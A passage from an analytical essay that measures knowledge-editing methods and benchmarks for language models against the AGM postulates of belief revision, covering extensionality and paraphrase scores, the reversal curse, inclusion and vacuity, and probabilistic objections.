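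This reading has a precedent in belief revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject refers to "a belief state (or database)" and traces one of the field's two roots to computer scientists who wanted to update databases. But under this reading, the postulates stop being standards of rationality, which a person would be irrational to violate, and become standards of product quality for a record of answers. The simulator view also undermines this reading more than the database view does. A database has one set of contents, whereas a simulator would have a different R for every context, and success in one context would be little evidence of success in the others.

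### When refusing an edit is reasonable

The discussion so far assumes that a model should accept p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates. An agent that accepts a self-contradictory input must then believe every sentence. Even when the input is consistent, a reasonable agent may find it so implausible that nothing could make her believe it.

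Belief revision theorists have therefore developed operations that do not always satisfy the success postulate. In David Makinson's screened revision, the agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to change, and she revises by p only if p is consistent with them. In credibility-limited revision, she changes K to the ordinary K∗p if p counts as credible, and otherwise leaves K unchanged. In selective revision, she may accept only part of the input. Someone who hears that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might accept only that it is no longer in Paris.

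Most editing benchmarks consist of inputs that a well-informed agent should doubt. Those in CounterFact are false, and Hase and colleagues note that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence. They want developers to be able to change any belief in a model, if only to test their tools on hard cases such as the moon being made of cheese, though they don't think editing has to handle 2 + 2 = 5. They also want models to resist false claims from untrustworthy users. Current evaluations do not distinguish between these aims, so a low efficacy score could mean that the editing method works badly or that the model is correctly resisting a false claim.

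How to interpret a failed edit depends on how the edit was made. A new fact in the prompt is a claim that the model can weigh against what it has learned, and rejecting it can be reasonable. Changing the weights directly bypasses this weighing, so if the edit fails, the editing method is the first thing to suspect. Training on documents falls somewhere between the two. Slocum and colleagues found that absurd facts needed more documents and that models abandoned them more easily. This is what we would expect from an agent that accepts only credible inputs, but also if the training simply had more contrary text to overcome.

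In credibility-limited revision, an agent that refuses p keeps K as it was. After a genuine refusal, then, the model should still reject p if it did so before, and its other answers should be unchanged. If the model now leaves p open, or if unrelated answers have shifted, it did not refuse the edit in this sense. Passing this check does not prove that the model refused, though. After 1,000 edits, GRACE left every unrelated answer intact and gave the correct new answer in only about 2 percent of cases, but not because the model found the edits incredible. GRACE keeps its edits in an external module, and in the single-edit tests Yang and colleagues traced its low scores mainly to wrong text that the model added after a correct answer. Showing that a model refuses edits would require varying their credibility, while keeping the method and the form of the question the same, and finding that acceptance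 rises and falls with credibility.

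## Does paraphrase generalization measure extensionality?

Extensionality requires the revisions K∗p and K∗q to give the same result if p and q are logically equivalent. The paraphrase score comes from making a single edit and then asking about it in several wordings. Both reflect the idea that wording shouldn't matter, but an editor can satisfy extensionality without scoring well on paraphrases, and vice versa.

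### One edit or two

Let p be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and q be "The location of the Eiffel Tower is Rome", and suppose for now that they are equivalent. Let f′(x | p) be the model's answer to a probe x after an edit worded as p. The paraphrase score counts how often

f′(x̃ | p) = o′

over the rewordings x̃. Extensionality requires

f′(x | p) = f′(x | q) for every probe x

and "every probe" includes questions about the Louvre, Italy and anything else the model has beliefs about. The table shows which metrics cover which combinations.

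| Edit request | Asked in the wording of p | Asked in the wording of q | Asked about anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded as p | efficacy | paraphrase score | locality, portability |
| Worded as q | – | – | – |

Extensionality requires that edits made with logically equivalent statements produce the same result. Testing it means making the edit separately with each wording and comparing the outcomes. *See the Unseen* (2024) describes the usual benchmark as providing one prompt for making each edit and using paraphrases only for testing. Adding more paraphrases doesn't test extensionality, because the edit is still made with only one wording.

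### What a failed paraphrase shows

An AGM agent who revises by p must also accept any equivalent sentence q, and there are two ways to prove it:

- From success and extensionality: success, applied to q, gives q ∈ K∗q. Extensionality gives K∗q = K∗p. Therefore q ∈ K∗p.
- From success and closure: success gives p ∈ K∗p. Since q follows from p, closure puts q in K∗p as well.

Neither proof comes from the editing literature, but both follow directly from the definitions. They show that the postulates require a high paraphrase score, so a failed paraphrase means that at least one postulate has failed, but not necessarily extensionality. By the first proof, either success or extensionality has failed, and by the second, either success or closure has. If the model gives the new answer to the edit prompt itself, then p ∈ K∗p, so closure must have failed. Even then, we can't tell whether extensionality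 holds, because the first proof relies on success for q, and nobody has made an edit worded as q.

Three simple editors illustrate this:

- One changes nothing. K∗p and K∗q are both just K, so extensionality holds, and every paraphrase fails because success does.
- Another translates each request into a standard wording and makes the model accept only that sentence. Both requests lead to the same model, so extensionality holds again. Paraphrases fail because the model doesn't draw even the simplest consequence of what it has accepted.
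- A third makes the model accept only the exact sentence in the request. Paraphrases fail in the same way, but the two requests now lead to different models, which violates extensionality.

If the benchmark uses the standard wording for its edits, the last two editors both get perfect efficacy and a paraphrase score of zero. A tester could tell them apart only by making a second edit, worded as q, on a fresh copy of the model.

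### A perfect paraphrase score without extensionality

The opposite case matters more, because good editors already have high paraphrase scores. An editor could accept the Eiffel Tower's new location under either of two wordings and draw all the consequences, but resolve the conflict with old beliefs differently depending on how the request begins. If the request is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it would remove the belief that the tower is in Paris. If the request is "The location of the Eiffel Tower is Rome", it would keep that belief and remove the rule that no building is in two cities or two countries.

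Both edited models hold p and q, so the paraphrase score can be 100 percent whichever request the benchmark uses. Both still place the Louvre in Paris and accept that the tower is in Italy. But when asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the first model answers no and the second answers yes. Each result alone satisfies closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and consistency, since AGM lets an agent give up either belief. The only fault is that the wording of the request determines which belief is given up, and nobody can detect this by examining one edited model.

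Such an editor can exist only for edits that conflict with K. If p is consistent with K, inclusion and vacuity already fix the result as K+p, and expanding K by an equivalent sentence gives the same set. So if the wording of the request affected what a model came to believe about Marta Veld, the invented person in the earlier example, the editor would also violate inclusion or vacuity. Extensionality adds a separate requirement only when the agent has to choose what to give up, as in most counterfactual edits.

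The results of real editors could well depend on how a request is worded. ROME and MEMIT compute their weight change from the model's internal activity at one token of the request, the last token of the subject. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that using the last token of the question instead lowered ROME's accuracy on a benchmark called KEBench from 77.9 to 44.1 percent on the original questions and from 68.4 to 23.6 percent on paraphrased ones. MEMIT's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 37.6 percent and from 64.3 to 27.1 percent, respectively. This experiment changed the token position and not the wording, so it doesn't test extensionality, but it shows that the outcome can depend heavily on a detail unrelated to the content of the new fact. No published study seems to have edited a model with two wordings of the same fact and compared the results.

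### Which statements count as equivalent?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, extensionality applies if (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), meaning that the equivalence can be derived without any premises. "The tower is in Rome" and "It is not the case that the tower is not in Rome" meet this condition, but most paraphrases in editing benchmarks do not. For instance, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) edits with the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for" and tests with "Tim Cook, who is employed by". In pure logic, "works for" and "is employed by" are two unrelated relations.

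AGM leaves room for a richer notion of consequence, because it requires only that Cn include classical truth-functional logic and behave in an orderly way (for example, adding premises must never remove conclusions). One can therefore choose a set M of rules about the meanings of words and define

Cn_M(A) = Cn(A ∪ M)

If M contains a rule that "works for" and "is employed by" mean the same, extensionality covers the Tim Cook paraphrase. But every belief set then contains M, so no revision can remove a rule in M. That is acceptable for true synonyms, though few pairs of phrases are exact synonyms. For example, a volunteer works for a charity without being employed by it.

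Sentences that differ only in an alias should not be treated as logically equivalent. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes a test in which an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, and the model should then name the same sibling for Prince Roger Nelson. The two names refer to the same man, but that is a fact about the world, which someone might not know or might come to doubt. An agent might have studied the family tree of Prince Roger Nelson and trust it more than the claim that he is the singer. If she has to accept that Prince has a sister called Marta Veld, who isn't in the tree, she may conclude that the singer is somebody else. If she has to accept the same about Prince Roger Nelson, she must give up the family tree. The two revisions end in different belief sets, and neither is irrational.

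Extensionality therefore doesn't cover aliases, and closure covers them only if the agent still believes after the edit that both names refer to the same thing. Before counting a failed alias probe against an editor, a tester should ask the edited model whether Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are the same person.

Aliases of the object cause a different problem. The benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) defines a test that a model passes by answering the edit prompt with another name for the new object, such as "the Eternal City" for Rome. Taken literally, this test conflicts with efficacy under the top-answer rule, since a model has only one top answer to a prompt. A tester could avoid the conflict by using the judgement rule and asking about each name separately.

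Converse relations are closer to synonyms. "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" are equivalent because of the meaning of "capital" alone. A logician would translate both into the same formula, such as Capital(Ottawa, Canada), after which extensionality holds trivially. A tester cannot assume that a language model performs an equivalent translation.

| Pair | What the equivalence depends on | Does extensionality apply? |
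|---|---|---|
| "p" and "not not p" | logic | yes |
| "works for" and "is employed by" | meaning, roughly | if Cn includes the rule |
| "is the capital of" and "has as its capital" | meaning | if Cn includes the rule |
| "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" | a fact about the world | no |

Editing benchmarks don't divide test cases the way extensionality does. *UniEdit* counts aliases as generality, while *EAMET* counts them as portability, and Zhang and colleagues also count reversed relations as portability. Paraphrase scores for the same editor can therefore measure different things in different papers.

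### Synonyms and reversed relations after an edit

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested ROME on both. To test what they call synonymous invariance, they changed a person's field of work, for example Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model then preferred "linguist" to "philosopher" as his occupation. To test bijective symmetry, they edited the capital relation in one direction and checked the other. If the edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should prefer "Canada" to "Italy" as the completion of "Rome is the capital of".

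ROME succeeded on at least 96 percent of the edit prompts, but its synonym score was only 52.4 percent for GPT-2 XL and 58.4 percent for Llama-2 7B. Its symmetry scores in the two directions were lower still, at 23.7 and 25.2 percent for GPT-2 XL and 33.4 and 33.6 percent for Llama-2. These figures use the comparison rule, and they could not have been higher under the top-answer rule.

Both tests are somewhat unfair to the editor, however. Niu and colleagues paired each field with one occupation, such as aviation with pilot, but aircraft mechanics also work in aviation. In some of the "synonym" failures, the model may have been right not to infer the occupation from the field. The symmetry test assumes that a city is the capital of only one country. A model that treated Rome as the capital of both Canada and Italy would have accepted the converse statement, but would still fail if it ranked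 "Italy" above "Canada".

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) address this second difficulty in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* by testing the reversed fact in two ways. (The paper first appeared as *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* and now includes newer models.) The reversal curse is the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot give A when asked about B. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England. The model must then answer the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?", and make a reverse judgement about whether the capital of England is Paris. They kept only edits for which the original model gave the old answer to the reverse question, so both reverse scores were zero before editing.

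The table gives percentages for Llama-3 8B on relations where the reverse question has a single answer. IKE is an in-context editor that also puts worked examples into the prompt.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Reverse question | Reverse judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 91.4 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| GRACE | 98.2 | 34.9 | 3.9 | 40.3 |
| WISE | 98.6 | 89.8 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
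| IKE | 98.0 | 93.5 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The reverse judgement, a yes-or-no question, tests the converse statement better than the open question does, because to answer the open question with "Paris", the model must also drop London, which follows only if England has just one capital. Even on the judgements, AlphaEdit's edits failed about 70 percent of the time, despite a paraphrase score above 90. GRACE did better on them, although its paraphrase score is far lower. However, each record has only one such question, and the correct answer after the edit is always "yes", so a model would also score well if the edit had made it more likely to agree with anything.

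The problem persists in newer models. On Qwen-3 8B, ROME scored 98.1 percent on efficacy but 0.3 percent on the reverse question and 35.7 percent on the reverse judgement. Xu and colleagues found that on Llama-3, most editors left the probability of the desired reverse answer unchanged or lowered it, while the old answer stayed about as likely as before. IKE raised the probability of the desired answer, but when it failed, the model mostly gave the old answer.

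A plausible explanation is how editors such as ROME work. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, a 2022 blog post on the method, a ROME edit carries over to new prompts that include the subject's tokens. Ordinary paraphrases keep the subject's name, but a reverse question omits it because the name is the answer, and a prompt that uses an alias may omit it too. A paraphrase score based on rewordings that all name the Eiffel Tower is therefore weak evidence of how an edit affects reverse questions or aliases.

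One workaround is to edit both directions explicitly. Current methods require this, according to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). An AGM agent wouldn't need the second edit. If K∗p is consistent and already contains q, vacuity makes revising it by q the same as expanding it by q, which adds nothing. The need for a second edit in current methods confirms that the first didn't add q.

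Kim and colleagues also found that the effects of an edit depend on the model as well as the editor. They trained small models, of about 206 million parameters, on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training text left out who the mothers and fathers were, although this followed from the other facts. Some models learned to infer the missing facts almost perfectly, but others did not. They then edited individual facts, replacing A's husband B with B′. Nearly all these edits succeeded in both kinds of model. The models that had learned to infer the missing facts usually also updated B′'s wife and the children's father, whereas the others almost never did.

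The difference was linked to how the models represented relations. In the successful models, a matrix M for each relation could score how well a subject s and an object o fit together, as sᵀMo. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, transposing the matrix gives the reversed relation without extra learning. How accurately this structure could be read from a model correlated closely with how far its edits spread (R² = 0.939). That measure of spread mixes converse facts with facts about the children, which need further premises. Kim and colleagues also don't know whether large models trained on ordinary text have the same structure.

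Correct answers in both directions don't have to come from a single stored fact either. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies training methods that reduce the reversal curse by making models predict missing words from both sides. Its evidence suggests that the resulting models still store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. Editing one entry could then leave the other unchanged, even in a model that answered perfectly in both directions before the edit.

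In belief revision, the counterpart to such a model is the belief base, a set of sentences that doesn't have to include its own consequences. Rocha and Wassermann (2026), in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, point out that belief bases allow dependence on syntax, whereas belief sets rule it out. The extensionality postulate still applies to the input when the beliefs form a base, so an editor that gives different results for p and q fails it even if the model stores them separately. Separate storage could explain the difference, though, since a request in each direction may reach a different entry.

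*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text and are less tied to reading order. These models can in principle represent a fact in both directions, but an edit fitted to one direction can still fail in the other. The paper proposes Multi-View Edit, which builds its change from both sides of the statement. If such an editor made exactly the same change whichever side the request started from, it would satisfy extensionality for that pair of wordings. Reversal tests cannot establish this because they check only one of the two resulting models.

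### How unedited models treat equivalent wordings

Even unedited models are inconsistent across equivalent wordings, so an edit does not cause every failure that follows it. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured this inconsistency with 350 base questions and four rewrites of each. Some rewrites put a sentence in the passive voice, some added a double negation, and some replaced "if A then B" with its contrapositive, "if not B then not A". Others negated the question, which reversed the correct answer.

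A model passes a family only if it gets all five answers right. The table shows the results in percent for models tested in April 2026 without chain-of-thought prompts. The last three columns give the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and that column's rewrite correctly.

| Model | Base question | Whole family | Passive voice | Double negation | Contrapositive |
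|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 84.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini had hardly any trouble with the passive voice, and changing "works for" to "is employed by" is a similar rewrite. It had the most trouble with double negation and the contrapositive, which produce sentences equivalent to the originals by logic alone and so fall under extensionality in its strictest form. Paraphrase scores therefore tend to include rewordings that models handle well and omit those that the postulate most clearly covers.

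A high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate from 60.3 to 85.4 percent of the families but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6 percent. GPT-5.4 improved on nested negations, but this was offset by a fall from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. Under a three-way acceptance rule, that answer counts as leaving a statement open while accepting its equivalent. This is a milder fault than rejecting the statement, but it is still incompatible with closure.

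These results give editing tests a baseline. If a model already fails on 15 percent of double negations, a similar failure rate after an edit is not evidence against the editing method. A fairer score would use only pairs of wordings that the unedited model treats alike for comparable facts.

Tests of converse relations need a baseline too, even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models chains of comparisons in which some comparisons were rewritten with the inverse relation, so that "A is before B" became "B is after A". GPT-5's accuracy on the rewritten problems was 90.5 percent when the rewritten comparisons were mostly at the end of the chain, and 82.8 percent when they were spread at random. Both cases had the same facts and the same number of rewritten comparisons, so the model's accuracy depended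 on which comparisons were rewritten.

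## When can an edit violate inclusion or vacuity?

Inclusion (K∗p ⊆ K+p) and vacuity (K∗p = K+p if ¬p ∉ K) both compare revision with simple expansion. Together they either determine the result of an edit completely or place no constraint on it, depending on what the model believed before the edit.

### Conflicting edits satisfy both postulates automatically

Suppose a model holds ¬p and an edit is meant to make it hold p. The definitions then rule out a violation of either postulate:

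1. K+p contains everything in K, including ¬p, and it also contains p.
2. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so K+p contains every sentence in the language.
3. Whatever K∗p turns out to contain is therefore in K+p, and inclusion holds.
4. Vacuity applies only if ¬p ∉ K. Since ¬p ∈ K, it requires nothing and holds as well.

The argument doesn't depend on the editing method or on what the edited model outputs. Freund and Lehmann distinguish mild revisions (¬p ∉ K) from severe ones (¬p ∈ K), and inclusion and vacuity constrain only the mild ones.

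In the Eiffel Tower example, the conflict depends partly on the belief that no building is in two cities. If the model lacked that belief, K would not rule out the tower being in both cities, and the edit would not conflict with K. Vacuity would then require the model to keep believing that the tower is in Paris. An editor that replaced Paris with Rome, which every benchmark counts as success, would violate vacuity. So to establish that the edit conflicts with K, a tester has to check beforehand both that the model answers "Paris" and that it answers "no" when asked whether the tower is in Rome.

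An edit that conflicts with a model's existing beliefs can have very odd results. A model that believes the tower is not in Rome is also committed to "Either the tower is not in Rome or the Moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement follows from either half. Suppose an edit replaces the belief about the tower with "The tower is in Rome" but keeps the "or" statement. The model must then conclude that the Moon is made of cheese. All six postulates allow this, provided the model also gives up any contrary beliefs about the Moon. They even allow the model to discard all its old beliefs.

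Freund and Lehmann list this freedom among the main criticisms of AGM, because the postulates do not seem to make an agent keep as much as possible when the new sentence conflicts with K. They add a postulate under which any two belief sets that contain ¬p have the same revision by p, and they prove that it is compatible with the AGM postulates. So AGM allows the result of a conflicting edit to depend only on the new sentence, whatever else the model believed.

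### What the postulates require of a non-conflicting edit

If ¬p ∉ K, vacuity applies and the result has to be K+p. A fact about classical logic turns this into something a tester can check. Write p → q for the statement that is false only if p is true and q is false. Then

q ∈ K+p if and only if (p → q) ∈ K

In other words, the model should hold q after the edit exactly when it was already committed to "if p, then q". This gives three cases for any probe q:

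- The model held q before the edit. It must still hold q.
- The model did not hold q but held p → q. It must now hold q.
- The model held neither. It must not hold q now.

A failure in either of the first two cases violates vacuity, and a failure in the third violates inclusion.

The table applies this to the earlier birthplace example, in which the edit adds "Marta Veld was born in Rome" to a model with no beliefs about her.

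| Statement | Before the edit | Required after the edit | Postulate violated otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in Paris | held | held | vacuity |
| Marta Veld was born in Italy | open | held | vacuity |
| Marta Veld was not born in France | open | open | inclusion |
| Marta Veld speaks Italian | open | open | inclusion |
| Marta Veld is a painter | open | open | inclusion |

The third row is correct because the example's belief set has no rule against a person being born in two countries, though it does have one against a building being in two. With such a rule, the model would have to believe the statement. Similarly, the model may conclude that she speaks Italian only if it already believed that everyone born in Rome does, or at least that she would if she had been born there. If it starts describing her as an Italian painter because many Romans in its training text were painters,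 it has formed a belief that inclusion forbids.

Some authors use a weaker condition called preservation, which only requires the model to keep its old beliefs if p doesn't conflict with them. Shear and Fitelson point out in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (2018) that preservation is equivalent to vacuity if the other postulates hold. But the distinction helps identify which postulate an edit violates. For example, a model that keeps every old belief but doesn't infer that she was born in Italy satisfies preservation and violates closure.

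In a third kind of edit, the model already holds p. If its beliefs are also consistent, K+p equals K, so any change to its beliefs would violate inclusion or vacuity. Under the comparison rule, more than a fifth of CounterFact's edits to GPT-2 XL are of this kind.

The acceptance rule also affects how many edits are non-conflicting. If the model's best guess for Marta Veld's birthplace is Prague, the top-answer rule counts that as a belief. If the model also believes that nobody was born in two cities, an edit to Rome is conflicting, and neither postulate can fail. An edit to her birthplace would then be non-conflicting only if it matched the model's existing guess. Testing these postulates on new facts therefore requires a rule that allows the model to believe neither a statement nor its negation.

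Contradictions elsewhere in K cause a similar problem. If K is closed under logical consequence and contains any contradiction, it contains ¬p for every p, so every edit is conflicting. Real models give contradictory answers, so if a tester combined all of a model's answers into one closed belief set, no edit could violate inclusion or vacuity. She needs a limited list of probes on which the model's answers are consistent.

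### What the datasets record about prior belief

The distinction between modifying a fact and adding one resembles the distinction between conflicting and non-conflicting edits. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call adding a fact "injection" and say that whether an edit modifies or injects a fact depends on what the model held before the edit. An injection can supply a missing date of birth or add another sibling or occupation to a list.

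However, a dataset written in advance can't record what a particular model believes. It can only make one kind of edit more likely. Most of CounterFact's edits presumably conflict with what the model believes, but a low probability for "Rome" doesn't show that the model rejects it. The other older benchmark, zsRE, consists of questions about particular relations, such as which country something is in. A question and its answer don't show whether a given model would reject the answer or has no view.

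The recent-facts sets are the most likely to contain non-conflicting edits. They include Zhang and colleagues' recent Wikidata facts, in the KnowEdit collection, and part of Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits. But a recent fact can still conflict with an old belief. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples is "Lionel Messi plays for the Inter Miami team", which may conflict with an older model's belief that he plays for Paris Saint-Germain.

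RippleEdits has three subsets. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of test questions kept for the weakest and the strongest model. Questions were dropped if the model couldn't answer them before the edit.

| Subset | Edits | Kind of new fact | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 2,000 | true, changed in Wikidata after July 2022 | 29 | 55 |
| Random | 1,000 | false, about subjects of varying popularity | 33 | 74 |
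| Popular | 1,000 | false, about subjects of much-viewed Wikipedia pages | 71 | 94 |

Cohen and colleagues added the popular subset because models often contain little information about obscure subjects, which makes random facts unsuitable for testing modification. This suggests that many edits in the random subset are meant to replace facts the model never had. These edits may be non-conflicting by AGM's standards, although Cohen and colleagues intended them as modifications.

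The filter behind these percentages does check prior beliefs. Before asking about a person's new siblings, the researchers confirm that the model can name the children of the person's new mother. They also keep only edits that succeeded. They don't require that, before the edit, the model gave the old answer to the edited fact itself or rejected the new one. Xu and colleagues come closer by requiring the original model to name the old subject when asked the reverse question. If a model says that London is the capital of England and believes that a country has only one capital, an edit to Paris conflicts with its beliefs. Yang and colleagues corrected answers that the model had got wrong, but a wrong answer to an open question can be a weak guess. None of these three checks sorts edits by whether the model rejected the new fact, left it open or already believed it, and the two postulates apply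 differently in each case.

### Adding a sibling and keeping the others

The preservation criterion in RippleEdits comes close to a direct test of vacuity. It applies to relations that can have several objects. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still count Tyka Nelson as his sibling. The test prompt has the form "The award received by … which is not … is", so a correct completion names an object other than the new one.

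Such an edit is non-conflicting unless the model believes that Prince has no other siblings. If it believes that Tyka Nelson is his only sibling, the new fact conflicts with that belief, and AGM would allow the model to drop either the claim that she is his sibling or the claim that he has no others. In the ordinary case, where there is no conflict, vacuity requires the model to keep the belief that she is his sibling.

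The table gives preservation scores, in percent, for two of the combinations that Cohen and colleagues tested.

| Editor and model | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT on GPT-2 XL | 100 | 20.0 | 100 |
| In-context editing on GPT-3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over three editors on GPT-2, preservation was also higher for popular subjects than for random ones, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that correct knowledge about popular subjects is easier to retain. These scores are based on few questions, between 0.4 and 0.6 per edit even before filtering. The scoring is also lenient. The model may write up to 20 tokens and passes if they contain any one of the old objects, so a model that could name all five of a singer's siblings before the edit and only one afterward could still score 100 percent. The in-context prompt begins with "Imagine that", which may lead a model to answer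 as if the new fact were true without giving up any of its beliefs.

Preservation also tests only one side of the comparison with K+p, whether old beliefs survive. A model that produced three more, made-up siblings for Prince could therefore pass. Detecting that violation of inclusion would require asking about people the model didn't identify as his siblings before the edit.

Cohen and colleagues' error analysis shows how violations of inclusion and vacuity could be told apart. They manually classified 200 wrong answers from each of several edited models. With ROME on LLaMA, 45 percent were abstentions such as "unknown", 34.5 percent were incorrect or irrelevant, and 20.5 percent repeated the old answer where a new one was due. If the edit didn't conflict with the model's beliefs and the correct answer should have stayed the same, an abstention means the model has lost a belief, which violates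 vacuity. A confident wrong answer may mean it has also gained one, which would violate inclusion. The published percentages don't give a rate for either violation because they combine questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers should not.

### Verdi, Bizet and Satie

Vacuity has critics, and if they are right, violating it may not be a flaw in an editor. A well-known objection is the three composers example. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin adapts it from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and it goes back to an example about counterfactuals by W. V. Quine.

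An agent believes that Verdi is Italian, that Bizet is French and that Satie is French. She then learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. This conflicts with her beliefs, so she gives up her views on both men's nationalities. The two men might both be Italian or both be French, but she still believes that Satie is French. She then learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, since all three could be French. But she reasons that all three could just as well be Italian, and she stops believing that Satie is French.

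Her last step violates vacuity, which requires her to keep her belief about Satie and therefore to conclude that Verdi and Bizet are French too. She began by believing that Verdi is Italian, and she would end up sure that he is French, although nobody has told her anything about France. Giving up her belief about Satie, as she did, seems more sensible.

The objection depends on her getting the news in two parts. If she had learned all at once that the three were compatriots, the news would have conflicted with her original beliefs, and vacuity would not have applied. The case is most relevant to sequential editing, where a non-conflicting edit can follow a conflicting one. The second edit may give good reason to doubt a belief that the first merely left in place.

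Lin describes two replies open to a defender of vacuity. The defender can argue that the agent is irrational, or that the story misdescribes what she learned. People learn facts such as "Verdi and Satie were compatriots" by hearing a music teacher say so, for example, or by seeing a chart that gives both composers the same colour. Once the story includes the actual evidence and what she believes about its source, the new information might conflict with her beliefs after all, or she might have no reason to give up the belief about Satie.

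Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, defend AGM in a similar way against another of Stalnaker's cases, in which witnesses of differing reliability report on coins in two boxes. They show that a model of the case can satisfy the AGM postulates if it includes what the agent believes about the witnesses and whether their reports are independent. But they also see it as a problem that the theory has no guidelines for applying it to a concrete case. Without them, it is often unclear whether an example refutes a postulate or only misapplies it.

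This defence is harder to use for direct edits to a model's weights than for facts stated in a prompt or in training documents, because a direct edit comes with no source, such as a teacher, chart or witness.

The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon raise another objection. An agent believes that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she is told there is a book on it, she should conclude that there is no magazine, as vacuity requires. But if she is told that somebody has just put a book on the table, she should leave open whether there is also a magazine. Lin replies that the second case leaves out the times. The agent's old belief was about the table before somebody put the book there. Once every statement specifies a time, the new information no longer implies that there is no magazine now, and vacuity gives the right answer.

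The same repair would change what editing datasets test. "Messi plays for Inter Miami" conflicts with "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" if he can have only one club, but adding dates removes the conflict, as in "Messi plays for Inter Miami in 2024" and "Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain in 2022". Many recent facts would then become non-conflicting edits. Vacuity would require the model to keep the fact about his old club, so an editor that overwrites one club with the other would violate it.

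### The clash with probability

A more general objection starts from degrees of belief. Suppose an agent follows the threshold rule with threshold t. When she learns p, she replaces each probability P(r) with the conditional probability P(r | p) and applies the same threshold. Shear and Fitelson call this Lockean revision and compare it with the AGM postulates one by one.

Inclusion survives. The statement p → r is true if p is false or if p and r are both true, so

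P(p → r) = 1 − P(p) + P(p) · P(r | p)

Subtracting P(r | p) from both sides gives

P(p → r) − P(r | p) = (1 − P(p)) · (1 − P(r | p)) ≥ 0

So P(p → r) is never smaller than P(r | p). If r reaches the threshold after she learns p, then p → r had already reached it. She could therefore have deduced r from her old beliefs together with p, which means that r is in K+p.

When a tester asks an unedited model "If Marta Veld was born in Rome, does she speak Italian?", the model's confidence in "yes" may reflect P(r | p) rather than the probability of p → r. Because of the inequality, a test based on that answer would then allow fewer new beliefs than inclusion does.

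Vacuity does not hold. Suppose an agent with a belief threshold of 0.8 knows that Marta Veld was born in either Rome or Vienna, and gives Rome a probability of 0.3. The agent is certain that Marta grew up speaking German if she was born in Vienna, and gives this a probability of 0.7 if she was born in Rome. Let p be "Marta was born in Rome" and q be "Marta grew up speaking German".

| Statement | Before learning p | After learning p |
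|---|---|---|
| p | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| ¬p | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| q | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| p → ¬q | 0.79 | 0.30 |

At first she believes q, because its probability is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. She doesn't believe ¬p, so learning p doesn't conflict with her beliefs, and vacuity requires her to keep q. But learning p lowers the probability of q to 0.7, and she gives q up.

The last row of the table is there because a threshold can produce beliefs that aren't closed. If she had given q a probability of 0.5 in the case of Rome, the drop would have been larger, but the example would fail. Both q and p → ¬q would have started at 0.85, and together they imply ¬p, so her beliefs would already have ruled out Rome even though ¬p itself was below the threshold. With 0.7, everything she believes follows from q and the things she is certain of, so her beliefs form a belief set in AGM's sense. The clash with vacuity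 is therefore a different problem from the lottery paradox.

Shear and Fitelson describe an urn of ten objects: four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An agent with a threshold of 0.85 believes that the object she draws will be black or a circle, which has a probability of 0.9. If she learns that it is red, the probability falls to 2/3. AGM requires her to keep the belief and conclude that the object is a circle, but 2/3 is below her threshold, so the threshold rule requires her to suspend judgement. They think the underlying disagreement is whether evidence that counts against a belief without contradicting it can ever be a reason to drop it.

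They also prove that the clash cannot occur at low thresholds. Suppose her beliefs are consistent and closed, she believes r but not ¬p, and she loses r on learning p:

1. She didn't believe p beforehand. If she had, closure would have made her believe p and r together, and P(r | p) would have been at least t. So P(p) is below t.
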